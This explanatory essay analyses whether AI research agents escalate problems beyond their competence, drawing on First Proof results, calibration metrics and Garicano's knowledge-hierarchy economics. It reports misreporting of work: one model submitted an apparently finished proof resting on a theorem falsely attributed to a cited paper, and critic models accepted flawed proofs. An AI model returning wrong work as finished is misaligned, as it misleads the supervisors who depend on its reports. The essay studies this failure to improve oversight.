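# Whether AI research agents can recognize problems beyond their competence and escalate them

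## What escalation is and how it is measured

A research agent is a language model that works through a research task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner, a file system or a search engine. One person can start many agents at once, but how many that person can direct depends a good deal on what the agents do when a problem is too hard for them. Escalation means passing a problem, or a decision within it, to a supervisor (a person or a stronger model) instead of finishing it alone.

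Suppose a mathematician directs twenty research agents, each working on a different question, and one of them reaches a proof it cannot do. The agent may report that the central step is missing and explain how far it got, which takes the mathematician some time to deal with. Or it may produce a twelve-page proof with a false step on page seven. Because that proof looks much like the other nineteen agents' work, the mathematician must either check all twenty results line by line or risk building on a false one.

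*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. None of the four systems solved Problem 4, in metric geometry. ProofCouncil, the agent presented in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), got somewhat further than the existing literature and made very clear in its write-up that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted what looked like a finished proof, but it deduced the answer from a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited. The theorem was practically the one it had to prove, and ChatGPT attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an older paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.

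ProofCouncil also runs mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but its set-up differed from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's. ProofCouncil uses a second copy of the model as a critic, requires its author model to mark each draft as ready or not ready, and spent $951 on the problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent $10 and worked from a single prompt, which included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". That instruction left it no permitted way to escalate, so the case doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that the problem was beyond it, or detected this but was not allowed to report it.

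An agent's competence is the set of problems it would solve correctly if it tried, given its tools and budget. The same model can therefore have quite different competence in different harnesses. On the nine problems that Schmitt and colleagues compare, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four at about 12 dollars a problem, and ProofCouncil solved six at about 350 dollars. A supervisor's span of control is the number of workers or agents he or she directs, and it shrinks as escalations take up more of the supervisor's time.

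### Three reasons to escalate

Agents stop and ask for help for largely unrelated reasons. The problem may be too hard for them (competence). They may lack a fact or not know what the supervisor prefers (information). Or they may be able to do the work but lack permission or a password (authority).

Guides for agent builders categorize the reasons for escalation differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists stagnation, epistemic uncertainty and "capability boundary" as conditions for a handover, the last of which is fairly close to competence. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, gives insufficient evidence, policy conflict and authority boundary as example categories. None of these three examples plainly covers an agent that has all the evidence and permissions it needs but still cannot do the proof.

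A rough test of whether an agent is stuck for lack of competence is whether a much stronger agent with the same files, tools and permissions would be stuck too. On Problem 3 of First Proof, ProofCouncil missed the link between its own method and a known conjecture in combinatorics, and with it a published theorem that would have settled further cases. In one sense it lacked a fact, but this was a gap in competence, because the fact was in the literature and a better mathematician with the same search tool would have found it. A stronger agent would still be stuck on a database question about "quick pit stops" that never defines how many seconds count as quick, because greater ability would not reveal what the user meant.

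The pit-stop question comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they should. The researchers removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of a set of coding and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated human. They chose tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time within three attempts when nothing is missing, to minimize the effect of lack of ability on the results. This design is right for their purpose, but it means that the benchmark, like many experiments on asking for help, tests the information reason for escalating. Whether an agent can recognize a problem beyond its abilities is mainly a question about competence.

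The two skills may well overlap, since both require an agent to stop and check before it commits to a guess, but I would not rely heavily on that.

Instructions that lack a definition are visibly incomplete, but a problem can be fully stated and still be too hard for the agent. A good score on tests for spotting missing information is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recognize a proof it cannot do.

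Records from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the common reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). Excessive difficulty is not on the list. The classification, which Claude itself produced, doesn't show whether Claude Code rarely meets a coding problem beyond its ability or rarely stops when it does.

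### The two errors

An agent can make two kinds of escalation error. A missed escalation occurs when it keeps a problem beyond its competence and returns it as finished. A needless escalation occurs when it escalates a problem it would have solved.

| | Agent keeps the problem | Agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's competence | Correct: the work gets done | Needless escalation |
| Beyond the agent's competence | Missed escalation | Correct: the supervisor learns of the problem |

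*SCOPE* (2026) uses the same grid to grade customer-service agents. The rows are easy to fill in there because, by rule, a handover is due once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. Research has no such rule, so both rows are harder to fill in.

ProofCouncil's run on First Proof contains an example of each error, if we treat the critic's verdict as the decision whether to escalate. On Problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the human referees later rejected because it rested on a technical claim that the cited papers do not prove. A supervisor who relied on the critic would have trusted this proof. On Problem 3, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, but the referees then found it correct up to minor revisions. In this case, the supervisor would have spent time on a sound proof.

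Counting missed escalations requires knowing which finished results are wrong. Abouzaid and colleagues needed about thirty expert referees for ten problems, and the referees of ProofCouncil's Problem 8 proof still debated whether it deserved rejection or major revisions. Developers can also misjudge their own systems' work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier batch of problems, reports that the company first thought its proof of one problem was likely correct and later concluded that it was not. Most of the evidence on escalation comes from coding tasks, largely because they have tests that pass or fail.

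Formal proof languages are a partial exception within research. In Lean, one such language, a computer checks every step, and an unproved step carries an explicit placeholder. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an automated prover, worked for 40 hours on one mathematical paper and returned 751 lines with two such placeholders. Aristotle's report identified both gaps as the paper's deepest content and beyond what it could automate. That is a good escalation, though the placeholders would have revealed the gaps even without the report.

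Needless escalations are also hard to count because once the supervisor takes over a problem, nobody learns whether the agent would have solved it. Experimenters get around this by having the agent attempt every task, including those it would have escalated. If the supervisor is a model, it helps to run it on every task too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies a junior model that can escalate to a senior one, does this and finds that the senior model also tends to fail on the harder tasks. An escalation can therefore count as correct in the table above without producing a solution, though it does prevent a wrong result from passing for a finished one.

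When the number of things worth asking about is known, recall and precision summarize both errors, failing to ask and asking needlessly. Trinh and colleagues define recall as the share of the planted gaps that the agent asks about, and precision as the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low. For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has 80% recall, 8% precision and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

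### Calibration and discrimination

An agent may make errors because it misjudges its chances of success, or because it judges them well but acts despite poor odds. Counting errors does not distinguish these causes, so in many experiments researchers ask the agent to estimate its probability of success and study that estimate separately from its decision. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) connects the two with a simple rule: the agent escalates when its estimated probability of being correct falls below a threshold. The best value for this escalation threshold depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with an unnecessary escalation.

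Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an agent gives 70% to each of a hundred tasks, it should solve about seventy of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

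ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the success rate in the bin, and conf(b) is its average confidence. A perfect score is zero. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, caution that binned figures only approximate the true error, and that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of it without further assumptions. Small differences in ECE between agents tested on a hundred tasks deserve little weight.

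Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. It is a cruder measure than ECE because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but it shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win that bet, with a tie counted as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect sorting.

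A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Agents A and B each attempt ten tasks and solve five. Agent A estimates an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B estimates 90% on the five it later solves and 60% on the five it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 80% | 75% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 25 points |
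| ECE | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fewest escalation errors at any threshold | 5 | 0 |

The two agents are similarly overconfident, and agent B has the worse ECE. (It succeeds on every task it rates at 90%, a gap of 10 points, and fails every task it rates at 60%, a gap of 60, for an average of 35.) Yet agent B is far more useful to a supervisor, because a threshold of 75% makes it keep the five tasks it can do and escalate the five it cannot. No threshold helps with agent A. At 80% or below, it keeps every task and misses five escalations, and at any higher threshold it escalates every task, five of them needlessly.

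Suppose the supervisor knows from past work how overconfident each agent is, and wants to see every problem the agent has less than a 50% chance of solving. For agent B, the supervisor can add the 25-point bias to the 50% threshold, which gives the 75% threshold that sorted its tasks perfectly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as shifting the threshold by that amount, so a supervisor who knows the bias can shift the threshold back. For agent A, the supervisor can subtract 30 points from every estimate. The agent then gives 50% to all ten tasks and solves half of them, so its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero. But its estimates are still useless for deciding what to escalate, because they are the same for every task.

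So a supervisor can correct a steady bias from outside, but that correction can't improve poor discrimination, because rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order and AUROC depends only on the order. *Beyond ECE* (2026) states this for any strictly monotone correction, one that never reverses or merges two estimates.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether code changes written by the same model were correct, on 100 programming tasks. The raw estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual outcomes, reduced this to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change the AUROC, which was 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), where 0.5 is chance. The corrected estimates were about right on average but gave little indication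 of which changes would fail.

A single adjustment can correct a bias only if the bias is steady. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but the error ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some comment-moderation decisions. Correcting for bias is probably even harder for a research supervisor, because research problems differ more from one another and there are fewer past results from which to estimate a bias.

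*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), which calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part", allows that a correction can improve the ranking if it uses information beyond the original score. A test suite or a second reader could provide that information. On Problem 10 of First Proof, the critic that had followed ProofCouncil's work from round to round accepted the unfinished proof at seven iterations. A fresh copy of the critic without that history rejected it every time, and the referees agreed that the proof was incomplete.

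## How referrals upward set a manager's span in knowledge-hierarchy theory

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) sets out the standard economic model of how referrals limit a manager's span of control. The model explains why many firms employ workers who handle routine problems and a smaller number of experts who handle the exceptions, and it gives a formula for how many workers each expert can support.

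### Learning, asking and span

Workers in the model run into problems as they produce, and their work yields output only if someone in the firm solves the problem. Some problems come up every day and others once in a decade. Nobody can tell from an unsolved problem who would know the answer. Without this difficulty there would be little need for a hierarchy, because people would take each problem straight to the right specialist, as they call an electrician when the wiring fails. (The electrician is an example from Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, who restate the model and test it on manufacturers.)

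Knowledge costs c per unit, and everyone who needs it has to acquire it separately. Asking for help costs the worker nothing, but the manager spends time h, the helping cost, on each problem that reaches her. She spends it even when she has no answer, because she has to understand the problem before she can tell whether she can solve it.

A firm's costs are lowest when workers learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to managers. If workers learnt the rare problems and managers the common ones, swapping what they know would reduce the number of questions workers had to ask. Managers who can't solve a problem pass it to a smaller group above them, who have learnt to solve still rarer problems.

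Suppose each worker takes on one problem per unit of time, and call the share of problems that workers pass up the referral rate. A manager's time is full when the number of workers, multiplied by their referral rate and by h, comes to one unit of her time. So

span = 1 / (h × referral rate)

If a referral takes the manager a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem, she can support 20 workers who refer half their problems, or 100 who refer one in ten.

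This is arithmetic, so it applies equally to a person who directs AI agents. But h is the manager's time relative to the worker's, so it rises as the workers get faster. If an agent takes an hour over a problem and the supervisor takes six minutes over a referral, h is 0.1. If a faster model attempts the same problem in six minutes, h is 1, and at the same referral rate the supervisor can direct only a tenth as many agents. She and her agents still get through as many problems an hour as before, so the number of agents a person directs is a poor measure of how much work gets done.

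The firm also sets the referral rate by deciding how much its workers learn. To find the best rate, assume the share of problems rarer than z falls exponentially, as e^(−λz). A large λ means a few common problems make up most of the work. A worker who has learnt everything up to z refers a share p = e^(−λz) of his problems.

Count a solved problem as worth 1, and let W be the average cost of sending a problem up, including all the managers' time it will take. A worker should keep learning until

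c = λpW

The left side is the cost of a little more knowledge, and the right side is what it saves, since λp is the frequency of problems at the edge of what the worker knows. A manager spends only h of her time on each problem, so a little more knowledge costs her hc per problem. She should learn until hc = λmW, where m is the share of problems that she passes up. Dividing this condition by the worker's gives m = hp, which equals 1/s, where s is the span. Each manager therefore passes up enough problems to fill 1/s of a colleague's time, so every level of the hierarchy has the same span.

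It remains to add up W itself and the net output per person, y, which is also what anyone's time is worth to the firm:

W = h × (y + (c/λ) ln s) + W/s

y = 1 − (c/λ) ln(hs) − c/λ

W consists of the manager's time and knowledge plus the 1/s chance that the problem goes up another level. Net output is one solved problem minus the worker's learning and his expected referrals. Substituting W = hcs/λ and simplifying leaves a remarkably short result, which holds when the firm can add as many levels as it likes:

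span = λ/c − ln h

referral rate = 1 / (h × span)

This example sets λ/c = 20 and h = 0.1. At that ratio, a worker gives up 5% of his output to learn the most common 63% of problems.

| | λ/c | h | Span | Referral rate | Worker's learning, as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 45% | 4.0% |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 40 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 24% | 3.6% |
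| Help costs half as much | 20 | 0.05 | 23.0 | 87% | 0.7% |

A manager's span widens when knowledge gets cheaper or when helping takes less time, but referrals fall in the first case and rise in the second. When knowledge gets cheaper, workers learn more and ask less, so each manager can support nearly twice as many of them. When answering a question takes half the time, the firm trains its workers less and they ask almost twice as many questions, which takes up nearly all the time the manager saved. The span therefore barely widens, and the firm gains almost entirely by saving on training. If h falls below about 0.043 in this example, workers learn nothing and refer every problem, and the formula no longer applies.

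Bloom and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two jobs. Ambassadors once decided on war and peace because asking the capital took too long, but easier communication has since reduced them to something like spokespeople. Nurses now treat many patients without a doctor because easier access to information lets them diagnose more complaints themselves.

The formula for the optimum probably describes language-model agents less well than the time constraint does. Human workers each have to learn separately, but a thousand copies of a model share the cost of one training run. And if a supervisor halves the time she spends on each referral, perhaps by asking for better reports, her agents don't become less competent as a result. If their referral rate stays at 45%, halving h doubles her span from 22.3 to 44.6.

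### Failures that announce themselves

Garicano's workers either solve a problem or know that they have not, so nobody returns a wrong answer as finished work. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2012) uses a version in which production takes place if the problem falls within what the worker has learnt. Otherwise, the worker asks the manager one level up, without knowing who has the answer.

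This assumption removes both escalation errors. Workers refer exactly the problems beyond their competence, so the referral rate measures only their competence, and a manager doesn't need to check anything they don't send her. If agents misjudge their competence, the formula no longer gives the right span. The assumption is reasonable for a jammed machine, which visibly doesn't run, but much less so for research, where a false proof like ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's in First Proof can pass for a finished one.

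The model also sets incentives aside by assuming that everyone wants the firm to produce as much as possible, so a worker who can't solve a problem has no reason to keep it. Garicano and Santos, in *Referrals* (2004), drop this assumption and study workers who may keep a problem even when they know a colleague would handle it better.

### Workers with a reason to keep problems

Someone who has diagnosed a case knows more about it than the colleague who might take it over. Garicano and Santos show that this makes it harder to pass valuable cases up than to pass less valuable ones down. A skilled lawyer is happy to hand her least valuable cases to a junior at a fixed price, which are the ones a junior should handle. But the junior most wants to keep the valuable cases, which he should pass up to her.

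A fixed price can't solve this. Suppose, for example, that a junior lawyer would earn $10,000 from a small claim and $40,000 from a large one. A senior lawyer would earn $15,000 from the small claim and $100,000 from the large one, or $10,000 by spending the time on other work. Large claims should go to her and small ones should stay with him. He won't sell a large claim for less than $40,000, but at that price he would sell her all his small ones too. If three claims in four are small, the claims he offers would earn her an average of $36,250 each, which is less than the price, so she doesn't buy any.

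Sharing the income works better. If the junior gets 45% of whatever the senior lawyer earns from a case, he refers the large claims (45% of $100,000 is more than $40,000) and keeps the small ones (45% of $15,000 is less than $10,000). But the senior lawyer does all the work for 55% of the proceeds, so she puts in less effort than the case deserves. Garicano and Santos prove that this problem worsens as the valuable cases become more valuable. Above some value, no contract the lawyers could sign after the case arrives will get it referred, so the junior keeps every case even though referrals would then do the most good.

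The proposed remedy for hoarding is a partnership. The partners agree in advance who will handle which cases and how they will split the income, including income from cases that a partner keeps. This makes hoarding less attractive, but it also weakens partners' incentives to work hard on the cases they keep. If the most valuable cases are worth enough, a partnership can always get them to the right person.

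The accounting firm Andersen shows how strongly these terms can affect whether people refer work. Its auditors often came across consulting work that the firm's consultants were better qualified to do. At first all partners shared all income equally, so auditors passed the work on, but the consultants felt underpaid. Under a new agreement in 1988, the more profitable side of the firm transferred 15% of its income to the other side. An auditor could then keep a consulting job and all its income, or refer it and receive 15%, and auditors began to keep the jobs. In 1998 the consultants sought arbitration to split the firm. Garicano and Santos also describe a New York patent law firm that fell apart amid suspicions that partners were hoarding clients.

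These cases were picked to illustrate the theory and do not test it. The best data that Garicano and Santos discuss cover injury claims that New York lawyers referred to one another. These data confirm that lawyers share the income, but they can't be used to count the claims that lawyers kept when they should have referred them.

AI agents don't collect fees, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. The closest equivalent to a fee is what developers reward during training or what users demand in their instructions. If a developer rewards only finished work, a referral brings the agent no reward, which is less than the auditors' 15%. Better self-knowledge wouldn't help much then, because the auditors already knew that the consultants were better at consulting.

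Garicano and Santos briefly mention that a firm can avoid the conflict by employing someone who only diagnoses and distributes cases, and so gains nothing by keeping one. This seems easier for software than for a law firm. A human firm must pay an extra worker to do it, and that expense limits how much the conflict can cost. Other economists have since studied different incentive problems that Garicano left out. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026), for example, examines how to pay researchers whose work only their peers can judge.

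### Tests on human firms

If Garicano's account is right, technology that makes knowledge easier to acquire should move decisions down the hierarchy, and technology that makes help easier to get should move them up. Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They combined their own survey of how plants are organized with a commercial database of the software firms had installed.

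The researchers used two kinds of software as measures of easier access to knowledge, and company intranets as a measure of easier communication. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems put a firm's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finance in one place, where a plant manager can look them up. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software does something similar for production workers. To measure who made decisions, the researchers asked whether plant managers or headquarters controlled investment, hiring, new products and sales, and whether workers or managers set the tasks and pace on the factory floor.

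Plant managers with ERP had more autonomy, and so did workers with computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both technologies were associated with a wider span for the plant manager. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for workers and plant managers, and had no clear effect on span. The numerical example also suggests little effect on span, since halving h there raised it only from 22.3 to 23.0.

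Firms that already give their managers more freedom might also buy more ERP, so Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor started. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have adopted the software for reasons unrelated to how they were run. For intranets, the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs that arise from national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results. Distance from Walldorf could still be related to other things that affect management, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence of cause and effect. ERP also lets people share data, so it's debatable whether it mainly makes information easier to access, though Bloom and colleagues cite survey evidence that it does.

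Caliendo and colleagues tested another implication on French manufacturing firms. They started with 553,125 yearly firm records for 2002 to 2007, and the records that remained after matching and cleaning covered 90.7% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees by occupation into up to four layers: owners, senior managers, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and manual workers.

In the theory, a growing firm that adds a layer at the top can let everyone below know less, because the new manager takes over the rarest problems. If the firm grows without adding a layer, its top manager has only so much time, so her subordinates must learn more and refer fewer problems to her. If wages reflect knowledge, then wages in the existing layers should fall when a firm adds a layer and rise when it grows without one. Caliendo and colleagues found both patterns, at every layer and in firms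 with any number of layers. The result is striking because economists have usually found that growing firms pay more, and common explanations, such as workers bargaining for a share of the profits, don't explain why wages would fall when a firm adds a manager.

Evidence from American law firms is consistent with this. Caliendo and colleagues report that Garicano and Hubbard (2007), using the 1992 Census of Services, found that law offices in larger markets had more associates per partner. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the field by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), reports that a later study by Garicano and Hubbard found that more knowledgeable partners lead larger teams.

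These studies make it fairly credible that firms organize themselves around scarce expert time. They are weaker evidence about referrals, because the researchers inferred those from autonomy, wages and headcounts instead of counting the questions people asked. Economists who had helped develop the theory also did much of the testing. None of this evidence bears on the theory's assumption that workers recognize problems beyond their competence. The lesson for research agents is mostly about the value of a supervisor's time.

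### AI agents in the hierarchy

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to an economy of such hierarchies. Their AI turns computing power into agents with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do workers' jobs or answer their questions, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. They find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, that non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, and that total output is higher with autonomous AI.

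This fits Garicano's theory. Autonomous agents that do routine work and refer the exceptions give experts many more workers to support, which makes expert time more valuable. An AI that only gives advice can't take over a worker's job, but it gives people who know little a cheap source of help.

Under the time constraint, the autonomous case could be very attractive. With h at 0.1, a person could direct 50 agents that solve 80% of their problems, 100 that solve 90%, or 200 that solve 95%. But these numbers hold only if the agents recognize every problem they can't solve. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025, latest revision March 2026), Xu, Hou and colleagues object that models which treat AI as one more layer of error-free knowledge leave out its most important weakness, which is that generative AI produces wrong answers that only someone who knows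 the subject can tell from right ones.

Xu and colleagues build a two-level firm in which junior workers refer hard problems to senior experts who can solve everything. All degrees of difficulty are equally common. In the case closest to research agents, an AI takes over the easiest fraction *a* of problems and gets each one wrong with probability *e*. Because a wrong answer could do serious damage, a worker checks everything the AI produces and redoes whatever is wrong. Checking takes less time than doing the problem by hand, but checking and then redoing it takes more.

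The firm's workers must therefore know at least as much as the AI, or they couldn't check it. In symbols, their knowledge x must be at least a. The time they need per problem is

1 − a + (checking time + e × redoing time) × a

and the firm's demand for experts is (1 − x) times the length of a consultation. Span is the ratio of these quantities, so it narrows when the firm needs fewer workers and widens when it needs fewer experts.

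The following numbers come from putting one of the paper's sets of illustrative time requirements into its formulas, with an error rate of 30%. Checking takes 0.4 of the time needed to do a problem by hand, redoing takes 0.8, and a consultation takes 0.5.

| Share of problems the AI handles | Workers needed | Knowledge required of workers | Experts needed | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
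| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7.1 |

At first the AI mostly saves workers' time. It takes over easy problems that workers never referred to experts, so the experts have nearly as many questions to answer as before. The firm needs fewer workers but almost as many experts, which narrows the span.

Two things then tend to reduce referrals. With fewer workers to pay, the firm can better afford knowledgeable ones, who refer less. And once the AI handles problems harder than those the workers would otherwise have learnt, the firm must hire people who know enough to check the AI's work. In the example, this happens when the AI handles about half of all problems. From then on, every improvement in the AI forces the firm to hire workers who know more, so referrals drop quickly and the span widens.

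More reliable AI has a similar effect. As the error rate falls from a high level, workers spend less time redoing problems, so the firm needs fewer of them and the manager's span narrows. When the error rate is already low, further improvement mainly leads the firm to hire more skilled workers, again because it has fewer of them to pay, and the span widens.

Xu and colleagues find the same narrowing and widening in the other three arrangements they study, where AI assists the workers, answers their questions before an expert does, or speeds up the experts. The narrowing there has a different cause, which is that the firm responds to the AI by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who at first send the experts more questions. This resembles what happens in Garicano's model when help becomes easier to get.

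The narrowing can be small. In the example above, the span never falls by more than 4%, and it later more than doubles. Xu and colleagues point out that their model fits recent employment data, in which firms that adopt AI cut junior jobs by 9 to 10% within six quarters and leave senior employment largely unchanged. Many other explanations would also fit, and the data do not show who checks the AI's work.

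The span in this model is the number of human workers per expert, so it doesn't directly determine how many agents a mathematician should run. The requirement that a supervisor know as much as the AI applies more directly, and it is a problem for research because fewer people can check agents' work as the problems get harder. Where researchers can use Lean, the requirement is looser because the supervisor only has to confirm that the agent proved the right statement.

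Xu and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that a worker with enough knowledge catches every error, although the referees of First Proof could not guarantee that they would. They also assume that the firm decides in advance which problems the AI gets, so the AI never has to judge whether a problem is too hard for it. Workers check all of the AI's output because they cannot tell which answers are likely to be wrong. An agent that was good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones could save much of that checking by flagging the doubtful ones, but neither this model nor that of Ide and Talamàs includes such an agent.

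## What missed and needless escalations cost

Garicano's formula for span leaves out both missed and needless escalations. The extension below adds them, using invented numbers for illustration. It does not come from Garicano or the other economists discussed so far.

### Span when agents misjudge their limits

Let p be the share of problems within an agent's competence. Let m be the share of the other problems that it keeps, and f the share of solvable problems that it passes up. (Garicano's model used p and m for other things.) The referral rate e is then

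e = (1 − p)(1 − m) + pf

The first term covers the correct escalations and the second the needless ones. Span is 1 / (he), as before, if the supervisor trusts whatever the agents return as finished. If she checks every returned result, and a check takes her time r, then

span = 1 / (he + r(1 − e))

Suppose the agents can solve 80% of their problems (p = 0.8), a referral takes the supervisor a tenth of the time an agent spends on a problem (h = 0.1), and a check takes half as long as a referral (r = 0.05).

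| | m | f | Referral rate | Wrong results, as share of all problems | Span without checks | Span with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgment | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 50 | 17 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 0.25 | 40% | 0 | 25 | 14 |
| Missed escalations | 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 18 |

An agent that needlessly escalates a quarter of the problems it could solve halves the supervisor's span, and she notices because her day fills up with easy questions. An agent that fails to escalate half of the problems it can't solve appears to double her span. But 10% of all problems now come back wrong without being flagged, which is one in nine of the results she receives. If she can't tolerate that, she has to check everything, and her span drops from 100 to about 18.

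With checks, the agent that misses escalations still seems slightly better than the one with perfect judgment, because the formula leaves out the time the supervisor spends on errors she finds. If each error takes as much of her time as a referral, the span falls to 15, against 17 for perfect judgment. Either way the difference is small, so good judgment helps little when the supervisor checks everything. It helps mainly by letting her stop checking, which raises the span from 17 to 50. To do that safely, she must know that the agent's judgment is good, and she can learn this only from results that someone has checked.

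A supervisor should accept some needless escalations in return for work she can trust. On these numbers, an agent that never missed an escalation could escalate 44% of the problems it was able to solve before her span fell to 18.

These figures depend heavily on r. If a proof checker such as Lean lowers r to 0.005, the supervisor can check everything and still direct about 41 agents that miss half their escalations, or 42 with perfect judgment. Spot checks also save time. If she checks one result in five, she can direct about 48 of the agents that miss half their escalations, including the time she spends on the errors she finds, but 8% of all problems still come back wrong without her knowing.

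*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to check for errors. A more careful check takes more effort and catches more errors, and she has to redo each task where she catches one. Finding an error therefore creates more work for her than overlooking it, which discourages careful checking if someone else bears the consequences.

Xu and colleagues give a condition for when an AI's work is worth checking at all. It saves time only if the AI's error rate is below

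(1 − checking time) / redoing time

where both times are fractions of the time it takes to do the problem by hand. With their illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.8, the AI could be wrong 75% of the time and still be useful. A hard proof may take much longer to check. If checking took 0.9, the limit would be 12.5%, and an agent with one wrong result in nine would barely qualify.

Giving the checks to another AI may not solve the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that this makes checking look cheaper, but that if the checker fails on the same problems as the agent, more errors get through while the share of verified work appears stable. In the illustration, r falls and the supervisor believes she has removed the 10% of results that are wrong, when she has removed only those that both models can easily spot.

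### When to escalate a single problem

An agent's m and f are the result of many decisions about single problems. Let b be the agent's estimate of its chance of success. If it keeps the problem, the expected cost is (1 − b) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the supervisor's time. Escalating is cheaper when

b < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost when the agent's estimates are perfectly calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of an escalation. If an error costs 4 times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. At a ratio of 10 the threshold is 90%, and at 50 it is 98%. If an error costs less than an escalation, the agent should never escalate.

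An agent might estimate its chance of success at 80% on each of a set of problems but solve only 60% of them. At a cost ratio of 4, it attempts them all, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. It fails on 40%, so the average cost per problem is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times the cost of an escalation. Its overconfidence has therefore made the total cost 60% higher than if it had escalated every problem.

The opposite error also adds cost, though less in this example. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success when its true chance is 80% escalates every problem at a cost of 1 each, when keeping them would cost 0.8 each on average. In both cases, the loss per problem is the difference between the true chance of success and the threshold, multiplied by the cost of an error.

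DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem generalizes this to any constant bias. A bias in either direction raises expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. If an agent overestimates its chance of success by 20 points and the proper threshold is 75%, it keeps every problem whose true chance lies between 55% and 75%, though escalating each one would have had a lower expected cost. A larger bias makes the agent also keep problems further below the threshold, and each of those adds more to the expected cost.

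The effect of a bias on average cost depends on the problems' true chances of success. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a 20-point bias in either direction raises the average cost by 9% at a cost ratio of 4, and a 10-point bias raises it by only 2%. The loss in the first example was as high as 60% because every problem had a true chance of 60%, which is inside the range where the biased agent decides wrongly whether to escalate.

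DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that any departure from the best threshold causes avoidable losses. This is slightly too strong, because a departure matters only if the agent's chance of success on some problems falls between the best threshold and the one it uses. An agent whose chance of success is always either 95% or 20% does equally well with any threshold in between.

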